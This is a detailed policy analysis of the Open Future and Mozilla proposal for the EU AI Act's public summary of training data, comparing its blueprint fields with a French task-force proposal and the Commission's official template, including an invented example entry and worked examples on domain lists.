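# The Open Future and Mozilla proposal for the EU AI Act's training-data summary

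## The EU duty to publish a summary of training data

The Open Future and Mozilla proposal is a June 2024 policy paper, with a draft form attached, on what developers of AI models should tell the public about their training data. It concerns Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act. Under that provision, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must tell the public what it trained the model on, in a "sufficiently detailed summary". Providers must use a template from the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the Act's rules on such models. The paper came out before the AI Office had written the template and was intended to influence it. The Commission published the official template on 24 July 2025.

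Open Future is a European think tank that works on open access to knowledge and data. The Mozilla Foundation is the American non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Their paper, *Sufficiently detailed?* (2024), lists Zuzanna Warso of Open Future as lead author, and Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla and Paul Keller of Open Future as contributing authors. Open Future's web page for the paper, dated 19 June 2024, gives it a different title, *Towards Robust Training Data Transparency*. The paper consists of nine pages of argument (the brief) and a three-page template in an annex (the blueprint), which Open Future revised in September 2024.

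### General-purpose models and their data

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality", meaning it can do many different tasks, and that developers can integrate into a variety of other systems (quoted in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The European Commission applies the rules to providers inside and outside the EU.

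Developers train these models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict pieces of text, images or sound from a very large set of examples. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on smaller, selected datasets, such as answers that people have written or rated, so that it follows instructions or does well in a particular field. Much of the pre-training data for language models comes from web pages, while fine-tuning often uses material that the developer commissioned, licensed or collected from its users. A summary that covered only pre-training could therefore leave out whole kinds of source.

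Recital 107, the passage in the Act's preamble that explains the summary, covers data from "the pre-training and training" of models. Warso and colleagues read this as every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning. The Act's definition of training data supports their reading, but only by analogy, because the drafters wrote it for AI systems rather than models. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current Act, the term means data used for "fitting" a system's "learnable parameters", and fine-tuning adjusts those parameters just as pre-training does.

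Leading developers used to describe their training data. OpenAI published the exact composition of the data behind GPT-3 but released nothing comparable for GPT-4, as Warso and Gahntz note in Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024). They write that companies gave up openness to gain an edge over their rivals. They add that some companies admit this, and cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4.

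Developers probably have reasons besides competition to keep their training data secret. Warso and Gahntz note that a company that opens up its datasets may draw scrutiny to itself. OpenAI told a British House of Lords committee that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material, and a developer that relies on such material gives potential litigants evidence whenever it names its sources. In June 2024, Reuters counted training data among the industry's "most closely guarded secrets" in *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency*.

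### What Article 53(1)(d) and Recital 107 require

Article 53(1) contains four duties, and they differ mainly in who gets to see the result. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, which the AI Office and national authorities can request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
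- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- "draw up and make publicly available" the training-data summary.

Margoni and King (2026) consider this arrangement proportionate because sensitive information goes to narrow audiences under confidentiality and the public gets what accountability requires. Providers can answer demands for a more detailed public summary by noting that the authorities can already ask for the information. Publishers and researchers can reply that they will never see what the authorities receive.

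The article requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed" but does not list what it must contain. Recital 107 provides guidance. Recitals are not binding in themselves, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

According to the recital, the summary should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" to exercise and enforce their rights under EU law. A person or group has a legitimate interest if knowing what a model was trained on would help them use their rights. Copyright holders are the only group named, but "including" implies that there are others, and much of the brief is an argument about who they are. The summary should also be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Providers can meet this standard by listing the main data collections, such as large private or public databases, and giving a "narrative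 explanation" of their other sources. The AI Office's template should be simple and let providers write in narrative form. All of this should take "due account" of trade secrets and confidential business information.

The Act and its recital don't specify how much a provider has to reveal. A "sufficiently" detailed summary must be sufficient for some purpose, and the recital's purpose, helping people enforce their rights, calls for more detail than its suggested method guarantees. For example, a newspaper publisher may want to know whether a model was trained on its articles. If the provider reports only a large crawl of the public web, the publisher learns almost nothing. A list of the scraped domains would show whether the publisher's site was included, and a list of every page address would identify the individual articles. All three summaries are comprehensive in scope because they account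 for the entire crawl. But mentioning only the crawl hardly helps anyone enforce a right, and a provider could fairly call a list of millions of page addresses technically detailed. The recital gives no test for deciding how much detail is required between those extremes.

Other wording is also imprecise. The list of datasets follows the words "for example", so a provider might treat it as an illustration rather than a minimum. The text sets no threshold for "main" or "large". It requires the AI Office to take "due account" of secrecy but doesn't specify how much weight to give it. The Act's general confidentiality rule, Article 78, is not absolute either. Margoni and King point out that it is subject to the EU Trade Secrets Directive's limits for lawful disclosure and the public interest.

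Warso and colleagues write that the summary should not be "overly technical", in quotation marks, but the recital does not contain that phrase. The paraphrase may shift the standard, because a summary that only avoids being *overly* technical could include much more technical detail than one that is comprehensive "instead of technically detailed". The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *How to train your GPAI model* that the Act does not define "sufficiently detailed". In December 2024, Open Future still included the meaning of that phrase among the questions the AI Office had to answer.

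The summary matters more because the AI Office does not enforce copyright itself. Under Recital 108 (European Commission, *Recital 108*), the Office only monitors whether providers have a copyright policy and have published a summary, without checking the training data work by work. Anyone who suspects an infringement has to pursue it under ordinary copyright law, and the summary may be the only official account of the data they can consult.

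### The opt-out and the origin of the duty

The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or other material, without the permission of the author or publisher. Under Article 4, whoever does the mining must have lawful access to the works, and the rightsholder must not have opted out by reserving them. A publisher can opt out with a machine-readable notice on its website, for instance.

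Warso and colleagues read the AI Act as confirming that training a generative model is a form of text and data mining, so the opt-out applies. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a copyright policy to "identify and comply with" opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technologies where necessary.

Rightsholders have trouble checking this from outside. A publisher may see a crawler visit its site, but only the developer knows which pages ended up in the training set. According to the brief, the summary is partly meant to let authors and publishers verify that a provider had lawful access to their works and respected their opt-outs. How well they can do so depends on the summary's level of detail, which the recital leaves open. For example, a publisher that opted out in 2023 would need to know whether and when the provider scraped its site.

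According to the brief, the duty stems from amendments that the European Parliament proposed after organisations of authors and other creators raised concerns about generative models and protected work. Open Future adds that the requirement has since grown into a broader transparency obligation. Both claims come from the proposal's own side, and the second helps its case for looking beyond copyright. The final text supports them at least in part, since Article 53(1)(d) covers all content used for training, whether or not it is under copyright, and Recital 107 treats protected material as one part of that content.

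### Open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts open-source providers from preparing the technical documentation for authorities and the information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must release its model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights (the numbers learned in training), and information on its architecture and use.

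The exemption goes no further, so open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary. It does not apply at all to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The European Commission confirms in its published answers on the summary that the duty covers models under free and open-source licences. There is also a practical reason to require the summary for these models, since someone who downloads a model's weights can run and alter the model but cannot easily tell from them what data it was trained on.

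Providers that give their models away are also not exempt from the Act on that ground, because the definition of a provider in Osborne Clarke's copy covers models offered "for payment or free of charge". The Act does exclude models built and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that offers its model for general use may fall outside that exclusion, but the Act also ties "making available" to a commercial activity, so it is less clear whether the Act covers a purely non-commercial release.

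The brief does not discuss open-source models. Its authors wrote about providers in general, and the obligation on open-source providers comes from the Act.

### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the duty to publish a summary took effect on 2 August 2025. A provider that releases a model on the EU market after that date must publish the summary by the time of release. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to act against providers that fail to publish one.

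Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. The European Commission lets them leave gaps where, despite their best efforts, information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they state and justify each gap. The later deadline covers every model that was on the EU market when the brief appeared, including those whose secrecy the brief criticised.

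The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine for an intentional or negligent breach as 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million, even a small institute, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission must hear the provider before imposing a fine and must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has called technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice", but it wrote this about the most advanced models and their systemic risks and did not mention the summary.

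In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which has been in force since 27 July. The omnibus postponed the main obligations for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change Article 53, which requires the training-data summary, the fines in Article 101 or the starting date of August 2025. The omnibus does add a paragraph to an Article 53, but that article is in the EU's civil aviation regulation. It also amends the transitional rules in Article 111 of the AI Act, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the paragraph with the 2027 deadline for older models unchanged. The law firm Goodwin, in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, advises clients that the obligations for general-purpose models continue on their existing timetable.

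## What Open Future and Mozilla proposed, and why

Recital 107 does not limit legitimate interests to copyright holders, so Warso and colleagues conclude that the AI Office must design its template for other parties too. They name researchers, smaller AI companies, consumers, children, people at risk of discrimination and people whose personal data ended up in a training set. Their blueprint is an attempt at a form that all these groups could use.

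The copyright scholar Quintais (2025) reads the duty the same way and calls the blueprint "promising", although he discloses that he gave feedback on it. It is harder to say exactly who else has a legitimate interest, because the Act never defines "legitimate interests", as Buick points out in *Copyright and AI training data* (2025). The summary serves rights under EU law, and Quintais notes that a recital cannot create such rights, so a researcher or a consumer needs a right from some other EU law. For each group, the brief has to identify such a right and show that specific information about training data would help the group use it.

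### The interests behind the blueprint

Authors and publishers have the clearest case, because they cannot check from outside whether a provider respected their opt-outs. Quintais thinks a summary could help them check, and could also help establish whether the mining had the link to EU territory needed for EU copyright law to apply. These are good reasons to ask for sources and dates. However, Buick doubts that rightsholders can verify their opt-outs from a summary that does not identify individual works. Quintais considers a complete list of works impossible, because copyright needs no registration and ownership records are poor.

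People who want to know about their own data have the same difficulty. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out the least that a developer would have to disclose to meet various goals. It concludes that a description can reveal that a training set contains personal information, but that people looking for their own name or likeness, or creators looking for a work, need to be able to query the dataset and get a yes or no. The blueprint asks only for descriptions, so by this standard authors and individuals cannot use it to find out whether their work or data is in the training set, which is what they are most likely to ask. They can use it to find out which provider to ask, and about which source. *EU Training Data Transparency*, from Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing models and datasets, describes the summary as a "starting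 point" for investigations. It responds to the June version and was written by one of the people Open Future and Mozilla had consulted.

The brief's data-protection argument starts from the GDPR, the EU law that lets people access, correct and delete their personal data. Some providers had claimed that they could not specify what personal data their training sets contained. Warso and colleagues reply that EU data-protection authorities do not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. They also cite researchers who built search indexes over large training collections and could look up names, addresses and phone numbers. That is good evidence that people could enforce their rights, but it supports giving them a search tool, which the blueprint doesn't ask for.

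Warso and colleagues also respond to an argument providers might make, that privacy is safe as long as a model never reproduces personal data. They write that models can memorise training data and repeat it later, and that under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, merely storing data about someone's private life interferes with their right to privacy. They acknowledge that the European Convention on Human Rights does not bind companies directly, but add that states must protect people from abuses by companies.

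Later guidance from data-protection authorities partly supports the brief. In its consultation draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the European Data Protection Board accepts that a company scraping the web may find it impossible to inform everyone individually. A public summary may then be one of the few ways for people to find out that their data may have been scraped. The Board adds that even the company may struggle to determine whose data it holds, which limits what any summary could tell people.

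The GDPR requires less detail about sources than the blueprint does. According to CNIL's *Informing data subjects* (2026), guidance from the French data-protection authority, a developer that used many sources can generally name just the categories of source or a few main sources. CNIL considers it good practice to publish domain names, page addresses and collection dates, but does not require it. The AI Act could still require more, but the justification for the extra detail would have to come from the AI Act itself.

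In making the case for researchers, Warso and colleagues concede that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom but does not oblige private companies to share training data. They argue instead that states must create conditions in which scientists can scrutinise and replicate results, and that companies' terms of service can discourage independent safety testing. These arguments may justify a transparency law, but they don't determine which fields it should require. The brief asserts that researchers need the blueprint's level of detail, yet nobody can replicate a training run from a summary. In its December 2024 follow-up, Open Future suggests a more realistic use, which is that researchers who study false output could use the dates and subject areas of datasets.

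On discrimination, the brief argues that bias in one general-purpose model's data can spread to every product built on that model. Someone harmed by such a product might use the summary to work out who was responsible. Companies that build on the model could test the model more closely where the data look weak. The summary matters more to these companies when the model is open-source, because its provider doesn't have to give them separate information. The brief also cites the Charter's respect for cultural, religious and linguistic diversity, and says people should be able to see whether a model is likely to serve some groups worse than others. Statistics on the data are only a rough guide to this. Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give under-represented examples more weight during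 training.

The fair competition argument has the weakest basis in a right. Warso and colleagues write that secrecy helps established companies obtain preferential licences from publishers and keeps smaller ones from finding good sources of data. They cite the competition rules in the EU treaties, but those rules do not obviously entitle a start-up to learn who supplies its rivals. Providers also have the strongest commercial reason to hide the supplier names that would help competitors most, so the interest in fair competition conflicts with the recital's protection of trade secrets. Buick expects the duty to lead mainly to licensing deals with publishers and other owners of large collections, which could favour the AI companies that can afford them.

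The brief devotes one paragraph to consumers and one to children. It suggests that consumer organisations could use the summary to warn people about a model's limitations and to challenge unfair practices. It also argues that harmful material in training data could reach children through toys or educational software. It refers to consumer law and children's right to safety but names no specific provision. Information on filtering would be relevant to both groups, but a parent or regulator would learn more by testing the product.

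### Sources, datasets and stages of training

The recital uses the terms "data collections or sets" and "other data sources" without explaining the difference. Warso and colleagues use "data source" for where the data came from, such as the web, a commercial deal, a product's users or workers hired to write examples. They use "dataset" for what the developer trains the model on, after extracting, filtering and formatting material from one or more sources.

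A summary needs to name both datasets and their sources, because one source can feed several datasets and one dataset can combine several sources. For example, a provider might use posts from a web forum in a huge pre-training dataset and again in a small question-and-answer dataset for fine-tuning. The forum's users might never realise their posts were used if the summary named only the datasets, and researchers could not tell how the provider had used the posts if it named only the forum.

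The brief's view that the summary covers every stage of training appears in the June blueprint's question on sources. Version 2.0 asks for "all data sets that were used in training the model" and for the purpose of each "if applicable", giving instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) as an example. It has no separate field for the stage, which is odd because Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025) argues that a dataset's effect on a model is difficult to assess without knowing the stage at which the developer used it.

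### The fields in version 2.0

Warso, Gahntz and Keller's *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (2024), the revised form, is three pages long. It begins with the overall size of the training data, given as the number of works, tokens and datasets, and the datasets' size in gigabytes. Developers split text for a model into tokens, which are often parts of words. Different methods of splitting produce different counts for the same text, so the provider must also explain its method. In its 2025 feedback, Open Future adds that the choice of method can put some languages at a disadvantage.

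The provider then lists every dataset, with its name, size, share of the total, curator, subject domain, modality, languages and purpose. Open Future wants the complete list because a provider that had to report only large datasets could avoid reporting one by splitting it into smaller parts, for instance by language.

For each dataset, the provider must state which types of source it came from and add some details:

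- **scraped web pages:** the crawling method, the names of the crawlers and a list of the top domains;
- **public repositories:** the source and any licence;
- **copyright-protected content under licence:** the source, the licence and whether the deal is exclusive;
- **proprietary databases:** the source, any licence and whether it is exclusive;
- **users of the provider's products:** which products;
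- **synthetic data**, which the provider generated artificially: the method;
- **other data that the provider created**, for example through crowdsourcing: the method;
- **anything else:** an explanation.

Hugging Face supports listing the top domains because a short list can reveal a lot about a large crawl. In FineWeb, a public dataset with pages from four million domains, the top 10,000 domains account for 28% of the pages. A publisher whose domain is not on the list would still learn nothing about its own site.

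The provider must also give a date range for each source and describe how it complied with copyright law, including opt-outs. If it processed personal data, it must state its legal basis under the GDPR and how it protected people's rights.

A part on diversity covers what the provider did to make the data representative and, where feasible, the estimated proportions of languages, regions and other categories. The final part, on processing, covers how the provider filtered, sampled and anonymised the data, and how people labelled it. Open Future justifies these questions by arguing that filtering and anonymisation can change what a dataset contains. For example, someone who knows only that a provider scraped a social network cannot tell whether the provider removed names before training.

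The questions on labelling are harder to trace back to the brief, which does not list crowdworkers among the parties with an interest. Under the blueprint, the provider must state how it recruited these workers and what task it gave them, but not what it paid them. Shen and colleagues treat the protection of data workers as a separate goal and would include pay.

The blueprint's length is also a problem because the recital calls for a "simple" template. A provider that fine-tunes a model on hundreds of datasets would have to fill in the descriptive fields and sources for each one. Some questions are technical. One asks for the metrics behind a filter's cut-off point and mentions cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two items are when they are represented as lists of numbers. This is hard to reconcile with a summary that should be comprehensive "instead of technically detailed". Hugging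 Face praised the June version for balancing usefulness and feasibility, but warned that complicated requirements could exclude well-meaning developers with few resources.

### Changes between June and September 2024

Warso, Keller and Gahntz revised the blueprint after collecting feedback and holding a workshop with experts from industry, academia and civil society. Their *Sufficiently detailed summary* (2024) describes the stronger link between sources and datasets as one of the main changes. The June version asked about sources and datasets separately, so a provider could have reported that it scraped the web and licensed news archives, then listed twenty datasets, without revealing which datasets came from which source. Version 2.0 asks for the sources of each dataset, including the smaller datasets inside a composite one.

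They also added the names of crawlers, which website owners can compare with their own server logs. They made synthetic data a separate category and added the dates the provider generated it. In June, it had been grouped with data from human workers as data "generated by the provider".

Other changes made the form easier to complete. The June version asked for the actual proportions of languages, regions and other categories, while version 2.0 accepts estimates "where feasible". Providers no longer have to explain why each dataset suited its purpose. Open Future and Mozilla also dropped a question on whether anyone had reviewed the data ethically, who did it and what they concluded. They give no specific reason for this cut, saying only that the revision was meant to make the template clearer and "viable in practice". The ethics question was probably hard to defend under the recital, since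 rights under EU law rarely depend on whether an ethical review took place.

### An example entry

Hugging Face discusses the blueprint but does not fill it in for a real model. The entry below is invented. It describes a small fine-tuning dataset in a training set of 10 trillion tokens.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Name | AdviceMix; no public link |
| Size and share | 2 billion tokens, 8 GB; 0.02% of all training tokens |
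| Curator | The provider's fine-tuning team |
| Domain and modality | Humans; text |
| Languages | German, French and Polish, much of it informal |
| Purpose | Instruction tuning for questions about tenancy and consumer law |
| Sources | Two advice forums, scraped by the crawler HelpBot from their index pages (80% and 20% of the scraped text); guides from a legal publisher under a non-exclusive licence; synthetic questions from the provider's earlier model |
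| Dates | Forum posts from 2012 to 2025; guides from 2018 to 2024; synthetic questions from May 2025 |
| Copyright measures | HelpBot skipped pages with a machine-readable opt-out on the day of its visit |
| Personal data | Legal basis: the provider's legitimate interests under the GDPR; an address for access and deletion requests |
| Diversity | 50% German, 30% French, 20% Polish; the provider licensed extra Polish guides |
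| Filtering | Kept threads with a reply marked as helpful; removed duplicates and abuse |
| Effect of filtering | Removed more Polish threads, because fewer had marked replies |
| Sampling | A random quarter of the remaining threads |
| Anonymisation | Removed usernames and contact details; left names inside posts, because automatic removal garbled the text; deletes raw copies after a year |
| Labelling | 60 law graduates, hired through an agency, rated answers for accuracy; two checked each answer |

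The "legitimate interests" in the row on personal data are the provider's own, which are a possible legal ground for processing data under the GDPR. They are unrelated to the parties that Recital 107 is meant to help.

A Polish consumer group could see from this entry that the filter cut Polish material disproportionately, and test the model's answers in Polish. A rival company could approach the legal publisher, since the licence is not exclusive. Someone who posted on one of the forums about an eviction in 2016 would learn that the provider had scraped the site, that names in posts might still be in the data, and where to send a request. They could not tell from the entry whether their own post was in the quarter that the provider kept.

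## The Commission's template and the proposal's influence on it

Before writing its template, the AI Office held a public consultation on what a summary should contain, which ran from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and drew more than 430 responses. The European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), a set of slides from 17 January 2025, outlines the main positions. Companies opposed publishing page addresses, individual works, the percentages in which they mix their data and the details of how they process it. Rightsholders and NGOs wanted providers to disclose every source, down to individual works. The blueprint falls between the two. Providers would disclose the percentages and processing that companies wanted to keep secret, but only the top domains for scraped data.

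### The trade-secret objection

Anyone can scrape the public web, so developers compete partly by choosing better sources, mixing them in better proportions and filtering them well. A rival that knew the proportions could skip many of the experiments needed to find them. This is probably the best argument for secrecy, and *Copyright and AI* (2024), a position paper by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, contains a version of it. DIGITALEUROPE considers the composition of datasets, their preparation and licensing agreements highly confidential, and warns that competitors could exploit information on filtering and statistical properties. It accepts that the summary must be detailed enough to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

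Companies also told the AI Office that too much detail could create security vulnerabilities. The slides include no explanation of how, but, for example, an attacker who knew which sites a developer scrapes could plant misleading pages there.

The wording of the Act helps providers too. It requires only a summary, and Recital 107 mentions the "main" data collections and a narrative about the rest. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include some of the leading AI developers, published a template along these lines in *AI Transparency* on 14 January 2025. The template asks for the types of data, such as podcasts or books, the main sources, such as large public datasets or the scraping of public websites, and an explanation of how the company selected and used the data. CCIA's first principle is that transparency "may not compromise" safety, trade secrets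 or confidential information. This is stricter than the recital, because an authority can take "due account" of a secret and still require its disclosure.

Open Future and Mozilla hosted a panel in Brussels on 20 November 2024. According to Open Future, Meta's Ania Helseth said there that large-scale public data is indispensable for AI development and that companies need trade secrets to protect their business interests while they meet transparency goals. Abbas Lightwalla of IFPI, which represents the recording industry, replied that many developers already disclose their training data. This shows that disclosure is possible, but it could still put a company that competes on its data at a disadvantage.

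Open Future and Mozilla answered the objection in December 2024 with a two-step test. First, a provider should show that each kind of information meets the definition in the EU Trade Secrets Directive. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Open Future doubts that public datasets or open-source filtering software could meet this definition. The second step is to ask whether a public interest outweighs secrecy, since the directive lets EU or national law require disclosure on that ground.

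The test is a good answer to an earlier paper in which CCIA wanted trade secrets "safeguarded at all costs". It is a weaker defence of the blueprint's most demanding fields. Open Future argues that a rival would gain little from "high-level information" about composition, but under the blueprint providers would disclose the percentage share of every dataset and the metrics behind the filters. The second step also depends on the AI Act, because the directive permits disclosure rules without creating any. How much a provider must disclose in the public interest therefore still depends on the original question of what "sufficiently detailed" means.

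### The French proposal

France's advisory council on copyright, which reports to the culture minister, set up a task force on the summary in April 2024. In *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024) concluded that providers should publish the ingredients (the pages and datasets they collected) but need not disclose the recipe (what they did with them, including filtering and tokenisation). They base this division on Recital 107, under which the summary must be comprehensive in scope but need not be technically detailed. They apply the first phrase to the content and the second to the methods.

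Bensamoun and colleagues would require the address and collection date of every scraped page, with less detail needed only for material in the public domain or under a free licence. They accept that a list could run to billions of lines, but argue that companies able to build models with billions of parameters can produce one, and that rights managers are getting better at handling data on this scale. Such a list would be far more useful to authors than the blueprint. For example, a photographer whose pictures appear on a small site, outside any list of top domains, could search for the page and compare its collection date with the date of the opt-out.

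The list would include pages the provider later discarded. Bensamoun and colleagues argue that this protects the recipe, because a list of unfiltered material does not reveal the final selection. If a rightsholder complained, the provider could then prove that it had not used a particular page. However, Article 53 concerns content "used for training", and a list of everything collected would name works the provider never used.

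Providers could also point to the directive's definition of a trade secret, which the French report reproduces. Under it, information can be secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", even when each component is public. A developer that crawls selectively could argue that its full list of addresses is such a secret, and that a list of public datasets with their exact shares is one too. This is a problem for both the French proposal and the blueprint.

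The task force was more cautious about licences than Open Future and Mozilla were. It would have providers report only whether agreements exist and in which sector, because it considers the list of partners a trade secret. It acknowledges that this may seem paradoxical when companies announce such deals in the press. Its mandate covered only copyright, so it did not consider whether people need to know how a provider filtered or anonymised their personal data. Bensamoun and colleagues list Open Future among their contributors, along with Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

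### What the official template requires

In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission says it requires more specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights meaningfully. It also wants to preserve confidential information about sources and about how providers curate data and train models. It rejects a list of individual works because this would go beyond a "summary".

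| | Blueprint, version 2.0 | French proposal | Official template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and mix | Total size, plus the size and percentage share of every dataset | Size and data type of each scraped dataset | One of three broad ranges per modality, for all sources together |
| Scraped domains | Weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains by modality | Every page address with its date; domain names for open content | Top 10% of domains by size of content; for small and medium-sized companies, 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower |
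| Licensed data | Source, licence and whether the deal is exclusive | Whether agreements exist, and in which sector | Whether agreements exist, and for which modalities |
| Processing | Filtering, sampling, anonymisation, labelling and their effects | Compliance with opt-outs and other EU law | Measures on opt-outs and illegal content |

The ranges are very broad. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and a provider ticks a different box only if its total is smaller or larger than that. A model trained on 2 billion tokens falls into the same range as one trained on 9 trillion, which is 4,500 times as much text. The provider gives no breakdown by source, so a reader cannot tell whether licensed books made up half of the text or a thousandth.

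The European Commission asks for little about licensed data because the rightsholders concerned are parties to the agreements. That reasoning is sound for a publisher that signed a deal, but poor for an author whose publisher signed without telling them or a small AI company looking for a similar licence. For private datasets from other third parties, such as data brokers, a provider must name those that are already publicly known but need only describe the rest in general terms.

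The Commission came close to the French position on processing. Providers describe how they respected opt-outs and avoided or removed illegal content, but the form expressly leaves out the selection of data to make a model more capable. Warso objects in Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) that a company could comply by stating that it used "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms". Warso also objects that people would be unable to check whether a provider had anonymised their social media posts. The second objection is stronger, because the Commission lists data protection among the interests the summary should serve, yet its form has no question on anonymisation.

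The official template goes further than the blueprint in a few places, including on synthetic data. Under version 2.0 of the blueprint, a provider describes how it generated this data. The Commission requires the names of any models on the market that generated it, with links to their summaries. For other models, including the provider's own unreleased ones, the Commission asks for information that can include a general description of their training data. This prevents a provider from training one model on scraped books, training a second on the first model's output, and reporting only synthetic data for the second. Rightsholders and NGOs had asked for this information in the AI Office's consultation. The French form has a question about the "templates used" for synthetic data, which is probably a mistranslation of the French word for models.

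The Commission also asks how crawlers handle paywalls, password-protected pages and opt-out signals. It recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a site that is missing from the published list of domains and used its content for training. This would give a small publisher a definite answer, which it cannot get from the blueprint's descriptions, but providers are free to ignore the recommendation.

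### The list of domains

The rule on scraped websites immediately caused confusion. A provider must rank domain names by how much content it took from each and list the top 10%, "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether the 10% applied to each modality or to all of them together, and how to measure the size of the content.

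Suppose a provider scraped 1,000 sites: 800 text sites with 1 GB of content each, 160 image sites with 50 GB each and 40 video sites with 2,000 GB each. A pooled list of the top 10% by size would have 100 places. The video sites would take the first 40 and image sites would fill the other 60, leaving none for text sites.

| Rule | Text sites listed | Image sites listed | Video sites listed |
|---|---|---|---|
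| Top 10% of all sites together | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Top 10% in each modality | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| Blueprint's top 5% in each modality | 40 | 8 | 2 |

Under the pooled rule, no text publisher would find its site on the list. Warso warned of the reverse distortion, in which large amounts of text would push specialised image and video sources off the list. Which modality is left off depends on the unit of measurement, which the template does not prescribe. Video dominates when a provider counts gigabytes.

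The pooled reading is hard to reconcile with the rule's wording, since a list with no text sites hardly represents "all modalities". But "where applicable" gives providers some room to argue for it, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* only repeats the 10% figure. The January draft was clearer. It would have required the top 10% "per type of data modality", as Slaughter and May also reported at the time, and let small and medium-sized companies list fewer domains regardless of modality, unless their model posed a systemic risk. The final version dropped the "per type" wording and the exception for systemic risk.

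The official percentage is twice the blueprint's, so a provider that applies it to each modality must name more sites than Warso and colleagues asked for. In a crawl of four million domains, the official 10% is 400,000 domains, though a small company would list only 1,000. The blueprint would require 200,000 or 100,000, depending on which of its two limits applied, along with weights showing how much each domain contributed. Open Future now also asks for 10% per modality.

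None of this applies to data that someone else collected and published. The Commission treats snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as publicly available datasets, so a provider only has to name and link to them. The blueprint has a similar gap, because a provider could classify Common Crawl as a public repository and report its source and licence instead of its top domains.

### Changes after the January draft

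Open Future attributes the lack of detail in the final template to strong industry lobbying. The changes from the January 2025 draft are consistent with this. The draft would have required providers to report the amount of text in tokens or bytes, the number of images and the minutes of audio and video. It also required the size of each modality for every category of source, including licensed, user and synthetic data, so a reader could have calculated roughly how the provider mixed its sources. The final version replaced the overall figures with ranges and made the breakdown by source voluntary. In the consultation, companies had opposed disclosing the precise composition of their data, but that does not prove that lobbying caused the change. The Commission may have found their trade-secret argument persuasive.

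Other changes brought the template closer to what Open Future and Mozilla wanted. The draft required providers to name public datasets that made up more than 5% of the data in their category. Open Future and Mozilla wanted a complete list, so that providers could not split datasets to stay below the threshold. They added that a single threshold would hide text datasets, which are small compared with video datasets. If the list could not be complete, they asked for a much lower threshold. The final template sets the threshold at 3%, applies it separately to each modality and requires providers to measure each dataset without splitting it.

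The draft also asked how providers removed "unwanted" content and let them decide what that meant. Open Future complained that this gave providers too much discretion. The final version asks only about content that is illegal under EU law. This standard is firmer, but it no longer covers harmful but legal material, which was one reason Open Future wanted information on filtering.

### How much the proposal influenced the result

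On 30 July 2025, six days after the Commission published the template, Warso claimed that the proposal had influenced it in three ways: the Explanatory Notice reflected the brief's account of legitimate interests, the summary covered every stage of training, and the form followed the blueprint's categories of sources.

The first claim has the best evidence. In the brief's introduction, Warso and colleagues write that the blueprint seeks to "strike a balance between serving" the various interests "in a meaningful way while respecting the rights of all parties concerned". The Notice describes the official template with the same phrases in the same order and presents them as an explanation of Recital 107, which contains none of them. Warso and colleagues also want researchers to be able to "critically evaluate the implications and limitations" of AI development, and the Notice uses the same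 phrase about a particular model. Two matches of this length are unlikely to be coincidence, so the Commission's drafters probably worked from the brief or from a submission that had borrowed its language.

The Commission did not adopt the brief's whole argument. Its Notice covers copyright, data protection, consumers, discrimination and diversity, research and competition, but not children. On competition, the brief's concern was preferential licences for large companies, whereas the Commission's examples are models trained on other models' output and users locked in to a provider that trains on their data.

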